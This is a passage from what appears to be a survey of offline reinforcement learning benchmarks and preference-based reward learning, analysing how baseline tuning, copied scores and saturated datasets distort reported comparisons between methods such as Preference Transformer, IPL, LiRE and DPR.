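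Noise is a problem on more of the datasets. On six of the nine, the gap between the best two methods is smaller than BPR's standard deviation, the only standard deviation the table reports. Averaging over five seeds makes the means more reliable than single runs, but if the competitors varied as much as BPR, none of these six gaps would exceed 1.1 standard errors. Differences between implementations add to the uncertainty. Diffusion-QL's published score on hopper-medium is 90.5, but *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) reports 96.5 from a re-run. This six-point difference is larger than the gap between the best two methods on eight of the nine datasets.

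The locomotion datasets can still expose a weak method. On hopper-medium, XQL scored 28 points lower than ReBRAC, and on halfcheetah-medium ReBRAC had a clear lead. But these datasets mostly can't be used to rank the best methods.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt found evidence that the locomotion datasets are also insensitive to how well an algorithm can stitch, or combine parts of different recorded paths. If one path leads from A to B and another from B to C, an algorithm that can stitch can work out how to get from A to C. Offline algorithms normally do this by improving a policy, estimating the values of the improved policy, and repeating. A "one-step" variant of BPR estimates only the values of the policy that collected the data, and improves on that policy once. On the six locomotion datasets without expert data, the one-step variant averaged 80.0 and full BPR 82.7. On the four medium and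 large AntMaze datasets, the averages were 29 and 78. A method that is much better at stitching would therefore gain little on locomotion, even though halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-replay leave plenty of room for higher scores.

### Where D4RL still separates methods

In 2020, most methods could cope with AntMaze's smallest maze but not with the medium and large ones. In the large mazes, eight of the ten methods in Fu and colleagues' table scored zero on both datasets, and the best, CQL, scored 15.8 and 14.9. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's table shows how much has changed:

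| Dataset | TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC | Diffusion-QL | BPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-umaze | 78.6 | 87.5 | 97.8 | 93.4 | 95.6 ± 1.0 |
| antmaze-large-play | 0.2 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 70.3 ± 8.3 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 0.0 | 47.5 | 54.4 | 56.6 | 72.1 ± 5.1 |

A score of 100 in AntMaze means that the robot reaches the goal every time, and scores on the smallest maze are close to that. The large mazes still left plenty of room for improvement in 2025, and the leading methods differed by 10 to 16 points. *Preserve Support, Not Correspondence* (Mu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method matches flow Q-learning (FQL), a strong earlier method, on Adroit and comes close to it on AntMaze. These two methods, at least, are hard to tell apart on D4RL.

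A wide spread in scores can also be misleading. In the large mazes, TD3+BC scored about zero, 60 points below ReBRAC, which is built on it. ReBRAC's changes include a deeper value network and a higher discount factor, and it was tuned for each dataset. Some of the gap may therefore come from settings that TD3+BC could have used too.

On Adroit, difficulty varies greatly between tasks. With data from people or from policies trained to imitate them, no method in the 2020 table scored above 10 at hammering, opening the door or moving the ball, and every score for moving the ball was between −0.3 and 0.2. Only the pen task showed useful differences between methods. On the human data, for example, behavioural cloning scored 34.4 and BCQ scored 68.9.

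The pen task still separates some preference methods. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared their method, FB-PbRL, with two others using human preference labels. FB-PbRL scored 70.2 ± 9.8, and DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model, scored 76.3 ± 14.4. These ranges overlap too much to show which method is better. The listwise method of Choi and colleagues scored 4.5 ± 1.8, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its need for repeated segments.

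### What the successors change

Rafailov and colleagues designed D5RL's tasks to be closer to real robotics. D5RL simulates three commercially available robots: the four-legged A1 and two arms, Franka and WidowX. The arms have to work from camera images, whereas most D4RL tasks supply exact positions. In one kitchen, the objects, lighting and camera angles change between episodes. To produce the data for it, people operated the simulated arm by remote control for almost 20 hours. D5RL also tests whether a policy trained offline improves with further practice in the simulator.

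Their first results show how hard it is to choose the right difficulty. On the A1 walking task, where the target score is about 1, behavioural cloning scored 1.006 and the best method with further practice scored 1.016, so the task left no room for improvement when it was released. On a task where the WidowX arm sorts shoes and toys into bins, the conservative methods scored 0.0, IQL 0.021 and behavioural cloning 0.152.

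Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) controlled difficulty more deliberately in *OGBench*. The benchmark has 85 datasets for agents that must reach any goal they are given, plus single-goal versions for ordinary offline reinforcement learning. For every type of task, the team aimed to include at least one version on which the best current method succeeds 20–30% of the time. This success rate shows that the data are sufficient to solve the task and leaves room for better methods. The longest task takes around 3,000 steps, compared with about 400 in D4RL's AntMaze, and one puzzle requires up to 24 separate moves. Many tasks require stitching, and some have random outcomes. The team also tuned its six reference methods, several of which then beat their previously published scores on older benchmarks.

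Nobody actively maintains the original D4RL code any more. Minari, from the Farama Foundation, provides new versions of the D4RL datasets, along with others, in a common format and with openly available code for generating them. The new datasets differ from the old ones, so Omi and colleagues warn that some scores, such as CQL's on AntMaze, may not match earlier reports.

The scale can differ as well. Minari supplies reference returns only for datasets imported from D4RL, so Omi and colleagues used each dataset's average return as the "expert" return. On their scale, a policy that only matches the average return of a mediocre dataset scores 100, but it would score well below 100 on D4RL's scale. Copying a D4RL score into a table of such results would make the comparison meaningless.

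Switching to Minari does not by itself remove saturation. Omi and colleagues left out several environments because every method they tested solved the datasets trivially. They then excluded five of the remaining 114 datasets from the analysis because their rewards were almost zero.

### What preference-based papers use now

Like Choi and colleagues before them, Yang and colleagues moved away from D4RL because of the survival instinct. They tested mainly on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots. Their 16 tasks use the ExORL datasets, which were recorded from agents that had no task and received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

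This design makes it hard to succeed just by staying within the data. Cheetah has to run forwards in one task and backwards in another, and a point in a plane has to reach each of four corners. No single policy that ignores the preferences can do well on all the tasks. Yang and colleagues generated 2,000 comparisons per task with a scripted teacher and reported returns out of a maximum of 1,000.

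| Task | Five earlier preference methods | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 199–220 | 961.5 |
| Walker, run | 89–96 | 503.7 |
| Cheetah, run backward | 74–136 | 333.9 |
| Quadruped, stand | 458–918 | 991.1 |
| Point, bottom right corner | 5–78 | 6.2 |

There is clearly room for improvement here, but the five earlier methods score almost the same on Walker. They differ in how they choose comparisons and learn from them, which suggests that something else limited their scores, perhaps the step from a reward to a policy. FB-PbRL changes this step too. Before it sees any preferences, it learns from the recordings which states different behaviours lead to, and trains a policy controlled by a short vector of numbers. It then uses the preferences to find the right vector and adjust the network.

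To test how much FB-PbRL's treatment of preferences matters, Yang and colleagues also combined the same pre-training with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. On Cheetah, this version averaged 536.6, compared with 621.7 for FB-PbRL and 313.4 for the best earlier method. It therefore kept about 70% of the gain on Cheetah, and about 40% on Quadruped. Complete systems can differ widely on the new data, but a comparison like this one is needed to attribute those differences to better preference learning.

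Preference papers such as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* still use D4RL, and Yang and colleagues kept the Adroit pen task because human labels exist for it. The newer tasks are close to saturation. FB-PbRL already scores above 900 on seven of the 16, including 983.3 for Cheetah walking backward.

### Harder tasks and weak baselines

Harder benchmarks make real improvements easier to see, but hyperparameters can also have a larger effect on the scores. Mu and colleagues' method generates several candidate actions for each state during training. In OGBench's giant ant maze, it averaged 3 with the default of 16 candidates and 45 after they tuned this one setting, while FQL averaged 9. Tuning therefore took the method from below FQL to five times FQL's score. This is strong evidence that the method can make progress in this maze, but how much better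 it is than FQL depends on whether FQL was tuned equally well.

D5RL shows how an old method can look bad on a new benchmark. In 2020, CQL had the best scores on two of D4RL's kitchen datasets, 49.8 and 51.0. On D5RL's camera-based versions it scored 0.0, while behavioural cloning scored 0.47 and 0.46 out of 1. Learning from images is harder, but CQL also scored only 0.068 on A1 walking, an image-free task that behavioural cloning solved completely. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods are unsuitable for realistic robotics at scale. Unsuitable settings or a faulty implementation are at least as plausible an explanation for CQL's low scores.

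Well-tuned reference implementations like OGBench's address this problem directly, and they would help on an old benchmark too. The 20–30% rule keeps differences visible only for a while. The best score in D4RL's large mazes was about 16 in 2020, which left even more room for improvement than Park and colleagues aim for, but by 2025 it was above 70.

Researchers can't copy baseline scores for a new dataset until someone publishes them, but copying can resume soon after that. Yang and colleagues ran the earlier preference methods themselves on the DeepMind Control tasks. But for a second comparison, with methods that receive the true reward, they took the scores of four of the five baselines from *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), which introduced one of the four.

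## What happens when the simplest method is run again with care

The usual baseline in offline preference learning is the Markovian reward model (MR), a small network that scores each state-action pair separately. MR takes little compute to train, so several groups have rerun it on the same robots, sometimes with the same human labels. The MR scores they got differ by more than the gains reported for most new methods.

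### The case for Preference Transformer

Kim and colleagues objected to MR for two reasons. Someone who watches a three-second clip judges each moment in light of earlier ones, but MR scores every moment on its own. People also care more about a few striking moments, such as a fall, while MR adds up all the rewards with equal weight.

Preference Transformer therefore computes two numbers for each step $t$ of a segment. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on all steps up to $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers $\sigma^1$ is

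$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^0_t\, \hat r^0_t}$$

Both numbers come from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each step in the segment, the network divides a total weight of 1 among all the steps, giving more to those it treats as relevant. The weight $w_t$ is the average share that step $t$ receives. If every weight were 1 and the reward did not depend on earlier steps, the formula would be the same as MR's. The weights are used only to train the reward model. To label the full dataset, Kim and colleagues feed the network the latest 100 steps and use $\hat r_t$ alone.

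Preference Transformer led MR by 29 points on the AntMaze datasets and by 21 on the walking-robot datasets. The comparison also included four datasets from Robomimic, a benchmark in which a simulated arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. People recorded these data by operating the arm remotely. On these datasets the lead was small, with Preference Transformer averaging 74.7 and MR 72.8.

When a scripted teacher supplied the labels, the gap between MR and Preference Transformer on the walking robots almost disappeared (79.6 against 80.1). On hopper-medium-replay, MR scored 62.8 with scripted labels and 11.6 with human ones. Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that scripted labels can mislead researchers, because human judgements are harder to model. If human judgements were too complex for MR, training it more carefully on the same human labels would not help much.

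Another of Kim and colleagues' experiments suggests that unsuitable hyperparameters could equally have caused MR's low scores. IQL assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, which isn't true of Preference Transformer's rewards, so they tried also giving IQL the previous step's predicted reward. Preference Transformer's average fell from 83.7 to 76.9 on the walking robots and from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze. They suspected that the cause was IQL's hyperparameters, which its developers had tuned for the ordinary setting.

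### The same labels with a better-trained MR

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, wanted to do without a reward model altogether. Q-learning computes values from rewards, but the equation also works in the other direction:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

If an action is worth 10, the next state is worth 9 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the action's reward must be $10 - 8.91 = 1.09$. Hejna and Sadigh's method, IPL, puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains $Q$ directly on the comparisons. The comparisons don't determine what constant to add to every reward, so IPL fixes it by penalizing large rewards. They show that DPO is a special case of IPL in which each segment is a single action and both actions start from the same state.

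For a fair comparison, they also trained their own version of MR on Kim and colleagues' human labels, with the same IQL settings and five seeds. They copied the first three columns of scores below from Kim and colleagues and measured the last two themselves.

| Dataset | True reward | MR, first published | Preference Transformer | MR, re-run | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 83.06 | 11.56 | 84.54 | 70.20 ± 35.0 | 73.57 ± 6.7 |
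| hopper-medium-expert | 73.55 | 57.75 | 68.96 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 74.52 ± 10.1 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 73.11 | 72.07 | 71.27 | 68.79 ± 5.6 | 59.92 ± 5.1 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 107.8 | 108.3 | 110.1 | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 108.51 ± 0.6 |
| Lift, one skilled operator | 96.75 | 84.75 | 91.75 | 98.84 ± 2.3 | 97.60 ± 2.9 |
| Lift, six operators | 86.75 | 91.00 | 86.75 | 90.04 ± 4.5 | 87.20 ± 5.3 |
| Can, one skilled operator | 74.50 | 68.00 | 69.67 | 76.40 ± 3.7 | 74.8 ± 2.4 |
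| Can, six operators | 56.25 | 47.50 | 50.50 | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 57.6 ± 5.0 |
| Average | 81.5 | 67.6 | 79.2 | 83.7 | 79.2 |

MR's average rose by 16 points in the re-run, from well below Preference Transformer's to slightly above it. The two Hopper datasets account for 13 of those points. On the other six, MR averaged 78.6 when first published and 82.8 in the re-run, while Preference Transformer averaged 80.0. So Preference Transformer's original lead on the eight datasets came almost entirely from Hopper, where MR had scored far below what it could achieve. Both groups used the same human labels, so the labels can't explain MR's low original scores.

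IPL would have beaten the copied MR scores by 11.6 points, but it scores 4.5 points below the re-run and trails it on six of the eight datasets, though mostly by small margins. IPL still has some advantages over MR, as it needs about 20% fewer network weights and its scores vary less between seeds, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2.

### Where the improvement came from

Hejna and Sadigh attribute the higher scores to careful tuning of the reward model and to data augmentation. Each time they train on a comparison, they take a random stretch of 64 steps from each 100-step segment, starting at the same point in both, and keep the label. This gives 37 overlapping versions of each comparison. Some will have the wrong label, because the stretch may leave out the moment that decided the labeller's choice. But the network can no longer simply memorise the examples, which is a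 serious risk on hopper-medium-expert, where there are only 100 comparisons. In a separate test, augmentation made a large difference to MR on Hopper.

The re-run MR therefore differs slightly from the method that Kim and colleagues ran. Hejna and Sadigh think this kind of augmentation can't be applied to reward models that use earlier steps. That is debatable, since a transformer can also take shorter segments as input, and augmentation might have improved Preference Transformer too.

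The number of training steps also matters. Hejna and Sadigh found that MR learned too little from short training on walker2d-medium-replay and easily overfitted on walker2d-medium-expert. They trained it for 20,000 steps on all eight datasets, so the improvement doesn't depend on tuning the number for each one. Kim and colleagues list at least ten training settings for Preference Transformer, including its 10,000 steps, but only the network design, loss and learning rate for MR.

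Even the size of the network can greatly change the baseline's score. In a test with small networks on Meta-World, Hejna and Sadigh trained MR on 4,000 comparisons per task with either 35 or 64 units per layer. On the button-pressing task, the smaller network scored 99.0 and the larger one 43.4. On the drawer-opening task, the smaller one scored 18.4 and the larger one 78.8. A researcher who copies the network size from another paper could therefore get a strong baseline on one task and a weak one on another.

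The re-run doesn't show that MR is better than Preference Transformer. On hopper-medium-replay, the re-run's standard deviation of 35 over five seeds gives a standard error of about 16 points, so MR's 14-point deficit is weak evidence that it performs worse. Hejna and Sadigh took more care with MR than Kim and colleagues had, but they didn't retune Preference Transformer. They also left out AntMaze, where Preference Transformer had its largest lead.

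### Running both methods again

Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran both MR and Preference Transformer themselves, with five seeds and the same human labels for the walking robots. MR averaged 77.7 and Preference Transformer 80.6, a gap of 3 points compared with 21 in the original table. IPL averaged 68.1, down from 79.1 in its own paper.

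Their new method, HPL, addresses a different weakness of MR. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, but people will prefer a clip of someone buying a ticket and winning to a clip of someone keeping the money. MR may then give a high reward to the purchase itself. Gao and colleagues built a tiny example in which a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. In the labelled comparisons, the risky action appeared five times and ended well three times. Over 500 runs, MR always predicted the labels correctly, but it gave the risky action the higher reward in almost half of the runs.

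HPL's reward for an action also depends on a compressed description of what happens next in the segment. To label the full dataset, HPL uses the much larger set of unlabelled recordings to estimate which futures are likely after the action, then averages the reward over them. In the example, most of these futures are bad, so the risky action gets a low reward.

On the four walking-robot datasets, HPL averaged 90.0, 12 points more than Gao and colleagues' MR. Hejna and Sadigh's MR, the best available run, averaged 87.8 on the same datasets with the same labels, which reduces HPL's lead to about two points.

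The baselines look suspiciously weak on the Adroit pen task. HPL scored 70.9 on the human data, while MR scored 14.1 and Preference Transformer 11.2. Imitating the segments that labellers preferred scored 36.4. IQL reduces to imitation when the reward is zero, so MR's learned reward seems to have been worse than no reward at all. Misleading labels may explain this, but so may unsuitable settings.

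Gao and colleagues report that reward normalisation, which rescales the learned reward before IQL uses it, can significantly affect the results. They therefore print the original papers' scores next to their own. To normalise the learned reward, Kim and colleagues divide it by the difference in return between the best and worst trajectories, while Choi and colleagues map the smallest reward to 0 and the largest to 1.

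On Hopper, such choices can change what the agent tries to do, because a constant added to every reward affects how much the agent gains by staying upright. If all rewards lie between −1 and 0, the easiest way to stop accumulating negative reward is to fall over, which ends the episode. Testing the reward model's accuracy on segments of equal length would not reveal the problem. This may be one reason Hopper scores vary so much between papers, but it can't be the only one, because Walker2d episodes also end when the robot falls, and MR's scores there were more stable.

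Even the scores for the true reward depend on who reports them. Kim and colleagues' true-reward runs averaged 84.4 on the four walking datasets, so Preference Transformer's 83.7 seemed to nearly match them. Gao and colleagues list true-reward scores that average 99.7, which is 16 points above Preference Transformer's score.

### Two reward models and three algorithms

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Uni-RLHF*. They built a platform for collecting human feedback and hired about 100 crowdworkers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers read a task description and studied five examples that experts had labelled and explained. The team also mixed in comparisons that experts had already judged, and discarded labels from workers who got too many of these wrong. In a trial on a driving task, these steps together raised agreement with the experts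 to 98%.

The team then trained a simple reward model and a version of Preference Transformer on the labels for 24 D4RL datasets. They combined each with the offline algorithms IQL, CQL and TD3+BC, the last of which adds imitation to a standard algorithm. The averages below are for crowdsourced labels and three seeds.

| Tasks | IQL: simple | IQL: transformer | CQL: simple | CQL: transformer | TD3+BC: simple | TD3+BC: transformer |
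|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (9 datasets) | 73.3 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| AntMaze (6) | 55.9 | 56.1 | 37.1 | 50.1 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Adroit (9) | 49.3 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

With IQL, the simple model does better on the walking robots, the transformer does better on Adroit, and they perform equally well on AntMaze. With the other two algorithms, the transformer does better everywhere. Yuan and colleagues conclude in Uni-RLHF that the transformer is more stable and performs better on average.

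Their results with scripted labels don't support such a general conclusion, because the simple model leads in five of the nine combinations of algorithm and task family. With TD3+BC on the walking robots, it scores 74.8 and the transformer 63.3, which reverses the order in the table.

Single datasets also strongly affect the averages. On hopper-medium-replay with IQL and crowdsourced labels, the simple model scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7. Without this dataset, the transformer would lead on the walking robots by about three points. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the same dataset produced most of the transformer's lead. On Adroit, most of the transformer's lead with IQL comes from the expert data for hammering, where the simple model averaged 91.2 with a standard deviation of 62.3. One failed run out of three would produce numbers like these.

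The next table shows how the two kinds of reward model have performed with IQL on the four walking datasets that Kim and colleagues used.

| Study | Labels | Seeds | Simple model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Kim and colleagues' own | 8 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Scripted | 8 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Kim and colleagues' own | 5 | 87.8 | not re-run |
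| Gao and colleagues | Kim and colleagues' own | 5 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues (Uni-RLHF) | Crowdsourced | 3 | 89.5 | 74.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues (Uni-RLHF) | Scripted | 3 | 89.1 | 85.8 |

With the same human labels and offline algorithm, the simple model's average ranges from 62.4 to 87.8. The original result is the lowest in the column and the only one in which the transformer is far ahead.

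Uni-RLHF also casts doubt on the AntMaze results, which had been the best evidence for Preference Transformer. On the four medium and large mazes with IQL, the simple model averaged 51.7 and the transformer 51.1, whereas Kim and colleagues had reported 20.2 and 49.4. The crowdworkers' labels might have been easier to learn from than Kim and colleagues' own. But the simple model also scored much higher in Uni-RLHF with scripted labels, which both teams generated from the benchmark's reward. It averaged 57.5 with these labels, compared with 26.3 in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

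A better design is a plausible reason. Uni-RLHF's simple model has three layers, limits the size of the reward and averages three networks, while the transformer is a single network. Kim and colleagues' MR had two layers and no limit on its output. Whatever the cause, a reward model doesn't seem to need memory of earlier steps to do well in these mazes. Kim and colleagues also compared trained AntMaze agents on video and preferred those from Preference Transformer, but the MR agents in that test were trained with the same weak baseline.

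The double backflip is still an argument for a reward with memory. Kim and colleagues point out that the reward must track how many times the robot has turned, and their agent with an MR reward failed to learn the trick.

### New datasets, old settings

Choi and colleagues compared preference methods on datasets where a policy can't succeed without a good reward. They trained agents with the true reward on eight Meta-World tasks and three walking or hopping tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and recorded everything the agents did during training. They stopped training when the agents succeeded about half the time on Meta-World, or were about halfway to their final return on the Control Suite, so the data contain many failures as well as successes. They also made mixed datasets for three Meta-World tasks by combining noisy expert behaviour, random actions, and expert behaviour for the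 wrong task.

They then checked the datasets by training with meaningless rewards. On the eight main Meta-World tasks, IQL succeeded in an average of 86% of trials with the true reward and 10% with zero reward, so these datasets can clearly show whether a method has learned a useful reward.

Unlike MR, the new method, LiRE, keeps segments in a ranked list and trains on pairs inferred from it. To place a new segment, the labeller compares it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If A ranks above B and B above C, LiRE can also train on the pair A and C without asking the labeller. This turns 500 answers into more than 5,000 training pairs.

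LiRE also replaces the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula with the total reward itself, which it keeps positive:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\hat r(\sigma^1)}{\hat r(\sigma^1) + \hat r(\sigma^0)}$$

The new totals must be in the proportions 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 to give the same predictions as totals of 1, 2 and 3 under the usual formula. This widens the gaps between the totals of the best segments, which gives the policy a stronger incentive to produce excellent segments rather than good ones.

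With 500 scripted comparisons per task, MR's average success rate over the eight tasks was 40.4%. Preference Transformer reached 40.9% and the method of Shin and colleagues 42.5%, while IPL reached 23.8% and DPPO 15.2%. SeqRank, an earlier method that uses short ranked lists, reached 50.3%, and LiRE 74.8%. Choi and colleagues write that existing methods were "rarely better than MR" on the new data. Yang and colleagues' 2026 re-runs fit this pattern, since five earlier methods scored almost the same on the Walker tasks.

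Choi and colleagues also tested LiRE's two changes separately, which makes it possible to see where the gain comes from.

| Task | MR | Ranked lists only | New formula only | Both (LiRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dial-turn | 50.20 | 65.87 | 77.27 | 79.07 |
| sweep-into | 24.80 | 24.87 | 49.73 | 49.13 |
| box-close | 10.33 | 22.73 | 11.27 | 51.53 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 0.13 | 1.33 | 8.27 | 79.13 |
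| Average of all eight tasks | 40.4 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 74.8 |

On dial-turn, the new formula alone lifts MR from 50.20 to 77.27, close to the full method's 79.07. On sweep-into, it accounts for the entire gain. On box-close, the new formula alone adds only one point, while the lists add 12 points alone and 40 when combined with the new formula. On some tasks, a one-line change to MR would have done as well as the full method, but someone who saw only the main results might credit the ranked lists with the whole gain.

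MR's learned reward did not help the policy on two tasks in these experiments. MR scored 9.6 on button-press-topdown, compared with 12.1 for zero reward, and 24.8 on sweep-into, compared with 24.7 for zero reward.

The appendix points to too little training as the cause. In the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained every version of MR and LiRE for 300 epochs, or passes through the comparisons. When they increased this to 5,000, MR's average rose from 40.4 to 56.7 with no change to the method. Doubling the number of comparisons had raised it only to 43.8. MR could therefore do considerably better with the labels it already had.

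Longer training also changes the explanation of LiRE's success, because its new formula seems to have served largely as a substitute for more training. Replacing the exponential with this formula improved LiRE by 29 points at 300 epochs (from 45.9 to 74.8), but by only 6.5 points at 5,000 epochs (from 74.6 to 81.0). Even the 6.5-point figure may be too high, because the table gives exactly the same mean and standard deviation for two different button-pressing tasks, which looks like a copying error.

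The ranked lists hold up better. With 5,000 epochs and the usual formula, they raised the average from 56.7 to 74.6. They also helped with human labels. One of the researchers answered 200 comparisons for each method on a new button-pressing dataset, and with the usual formula, MR succeeded in 38% of trials and LiRE in 78%. This is good evidence that choosing comparisons to build a ranking makes each answer more informative, although it comes from one labeller and one task.

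Choi and colleagues also tried the new formula with several competing methods on four tasks. With it, the method of Shin and colleagues averaged 58.8, SeqRank 58.9 and LiRE 73.4, so LiRE kept a clear lead. The formula did not help Preference Transformer or DPPO. In another discrepancy, the appendix gives the method of Shin and colleagues a score of 96.0 on lever-pull with the usual formula, while the main table gives 54.67. The two tables agree on the other three tasks.

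The poor results of IPL and DPPO call for similar caution, because Choi and colleagues ran both with settings from those methods' earlier experiments on other datasets. Just as MR had needed far more training than it got, IPL and DPPO may have needed different settings. The experiment shows that their advantages did not carry over to new data with the old settings, but it does not show how well they would do after a proper search for new ones.

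## Where the baseline scores in published tables come from

Researchers can copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper, rerun the released code with its default settings, or tune those settings before rerunning it. These scores look alike in a table, but they support different conclusions.

### Copied scores, default re-runs and tuned re-runs

A copied score comes from someone else's experiment. A new method's higher score is evidence of improvement only if both experiments used the same data, labels and way of measuring the result.

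A default re-run removes most of these differences and can expose a misprint in the original table, but the default settings may not suit the new conditions. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) published *CORL*, a library of ten offline algorithms with their D4RL scores. They found that CQL, with the settings from its original paper, did worse than reported on most tasks, and they had to tune it heavily for each family of tasks. On AntMaze, its value network needed five hidden layers, which hurt performance on other tasks. Some settings stopped working when the team moved them from one programming framework to another. A default re-run therefore supports the claim that a new method beats the old one as released, but not the claim that the new method's underlying idea is better.

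A tuned re-run can support that stronger claim if researchers tuned the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. Hejna and Sadigh's tuned MR, for example, scored 16 points higher than the result they could have copied. But researchers always tune a method for particular conditions. Tarasov and colleagues tuned CQL with the true reward, so their settings may work poorly with a learned reward.

### Eight papers and their baselines

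Two of the papers in the table below are unusually explicit about where their baseline scores come from. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use a caption to give the source of every baseline. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, print copied scores next to scores from their own re-runs. The eight papers are a small, non-random sample, so they can't show how common each practice is.

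| Paper | Copied scores | Scores the team measured itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh | True reward, Preference Transformer, first published MR | MR, after tuning the reward model |
| Yuan and colleagues (Uni-RLHF) | True reward, judging by the match with CORL | Two kinds of learned reward, with CORL's settings |
| Gao and colleagues | Original scores, printed beside the re-runs | MR, Preference Transformer, IPL |
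| Choi and colleagues | None, because the datasets were new | Earlier preference methods; IPL and DPPO with settings from other datasets |
| Tu and colleagues | Four baselines, and DPPO on six of nine datasets | DPPO on the other three, and two baselines of their own |
| Srinivasan and Knottenbelt | Nine competitors, two of them tuned separately for each dataset | None of the nine |
| Pang and colleagues | Uni-RLHF's scores | The same methods again, with Uni-RLHF's code |
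| Yang and colleagues | Four of five methods that use the true reward | Earlier preference methods |

Most of these papers mix copied and newly measured scores, so a single table may contain results from several different experiments. The methods may also have learned from different information. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's method learns from the true reward at every step, but three of its competitors had only preferences to learn from. Beating those three is therefore weak evidence of which learning algorithm is better.

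### One score, from CORL to a paper on diffusion rewards

CORL reports that CQL scored 95.11 ± 5.27 on hopper-medium-replay with the true reward, averaged over four seeds. Uni-RLHF reports the same mean and standard deviation, but its caption gives three seeds. The two papers' true-reward scores for CQL and IQL match to the decimal on all nine walking-robot datasets, so Uni-RLHF almost certainly copied them from CORL.

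They also used CORL's code and settings to train CQL on learned rewards. Here are the results on hopper-medium-replay, with the later scores from Pang and colleagues.

| Reward given to CQL | Uni-RLHF | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 95.11 ± 5.27 | 95.11 ± 5.27 |
| Simple model, scripted labels | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 2.25 ± 0.37 |
| Transformer, scripted labels | 2.08 ± 0.46 | 1.81 ± 0.01 |
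| Simple model, crowdsourced labels | 1.8 ± 0.0 | 2.30 ± 0.40 |
| Transformer, crowdsourced labels | 52.97 ± 13.04 | 1.81 ± 0.01 |
| DPR, scripted labels | – | 94.71 ± 2.26 |
| DPR, crowdsourced labels | – | 90.16 ± 1.04 |

A normalised score of 2.1 corresponds to a return of about 48, compared with 3,075 for a score of 95.11. Yuan and colleagues called the failure a "policy collapse".

Bad rewards are unlikely to explain CQL's poor results. On the same dataset, IQL scored 87.1 with the simple reward model trained on crowdsourced labels and 70.1 with the one trained on scripted labels, so the learned rewards were good enough for IQL. With those rewards, CQL did much worse than behavioural cloning, which scored 29.8 in CORL.

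On the expert data for Adroit, the pattern is reversed. With the true reward, CQL scored −1.4 on the pen task, −0.3 on opening the door and 0.3 on hammering. With the simple model and scripted labels, it scored 138.3, 103.9 and 120.2. This is probably because a given set of CQL settings works with some rewards and fails with others, for reasons that have little to do with how well the reward captures the task. The learned reward can't plausibly capture these tasks better than the true reward, which generated its labels.

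Pang and colleagues mark the Uni-RLHF columns as copied, and state that all their own experiments use the Uni-RLHF code. On hopper-medium-replay they got 2.25, close to the 2.1 that Uni-RLHF had reported, so the low score is not a misprint. But the re-run used the same settings, so unsuitable settings could still explain the score. The true-reward column also repeats CORL's figures, though the table doesn't mark it as copied.

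### What one cell does to an average

The new method, DPR, computes its reward with a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from data. Pang and colleagues add noise to a state-action pair and measure the network's error when it predicts that noise. They train the network to make small errors on pairs from preferred segments and large errors on pairs from rejected ones. The score $D = \exp(-\text{error}^2)$ is therefore near 1 for preferred behaviour and near 0 for rejected behaviour.

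With CQL and scripted labels, DPR averages 78.49 over the nine walking-robot datasets, while the copied average for the simple reward model is 50.9. Of this 27.6-point lead, hopper-medium-replay alone contributes

$$\frac{94.71 - 2.1}{9} \approx 10.3$$

The re-run transformer is the strongest baseline in this comparison. Its nine scores average 59.7, although the paper gives the average as 54.26. DPR leads it by about 19 points, and more than half of that lead comes from the one dataset where CQL collapsed.

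In four of the paper's six tables, the printed average for the re-run transformer is two to six points too low. With IQL and crowdsourced labels, for example, the table gives 71.49, but the nine scores above it average 75.7. DPR's average of 78.75 is correct, so its lead is three points, not seven. Since neither baseline collapsed with IQL, the three-point lead is probably the better estimate of how much DPR improves on earlier rewards.

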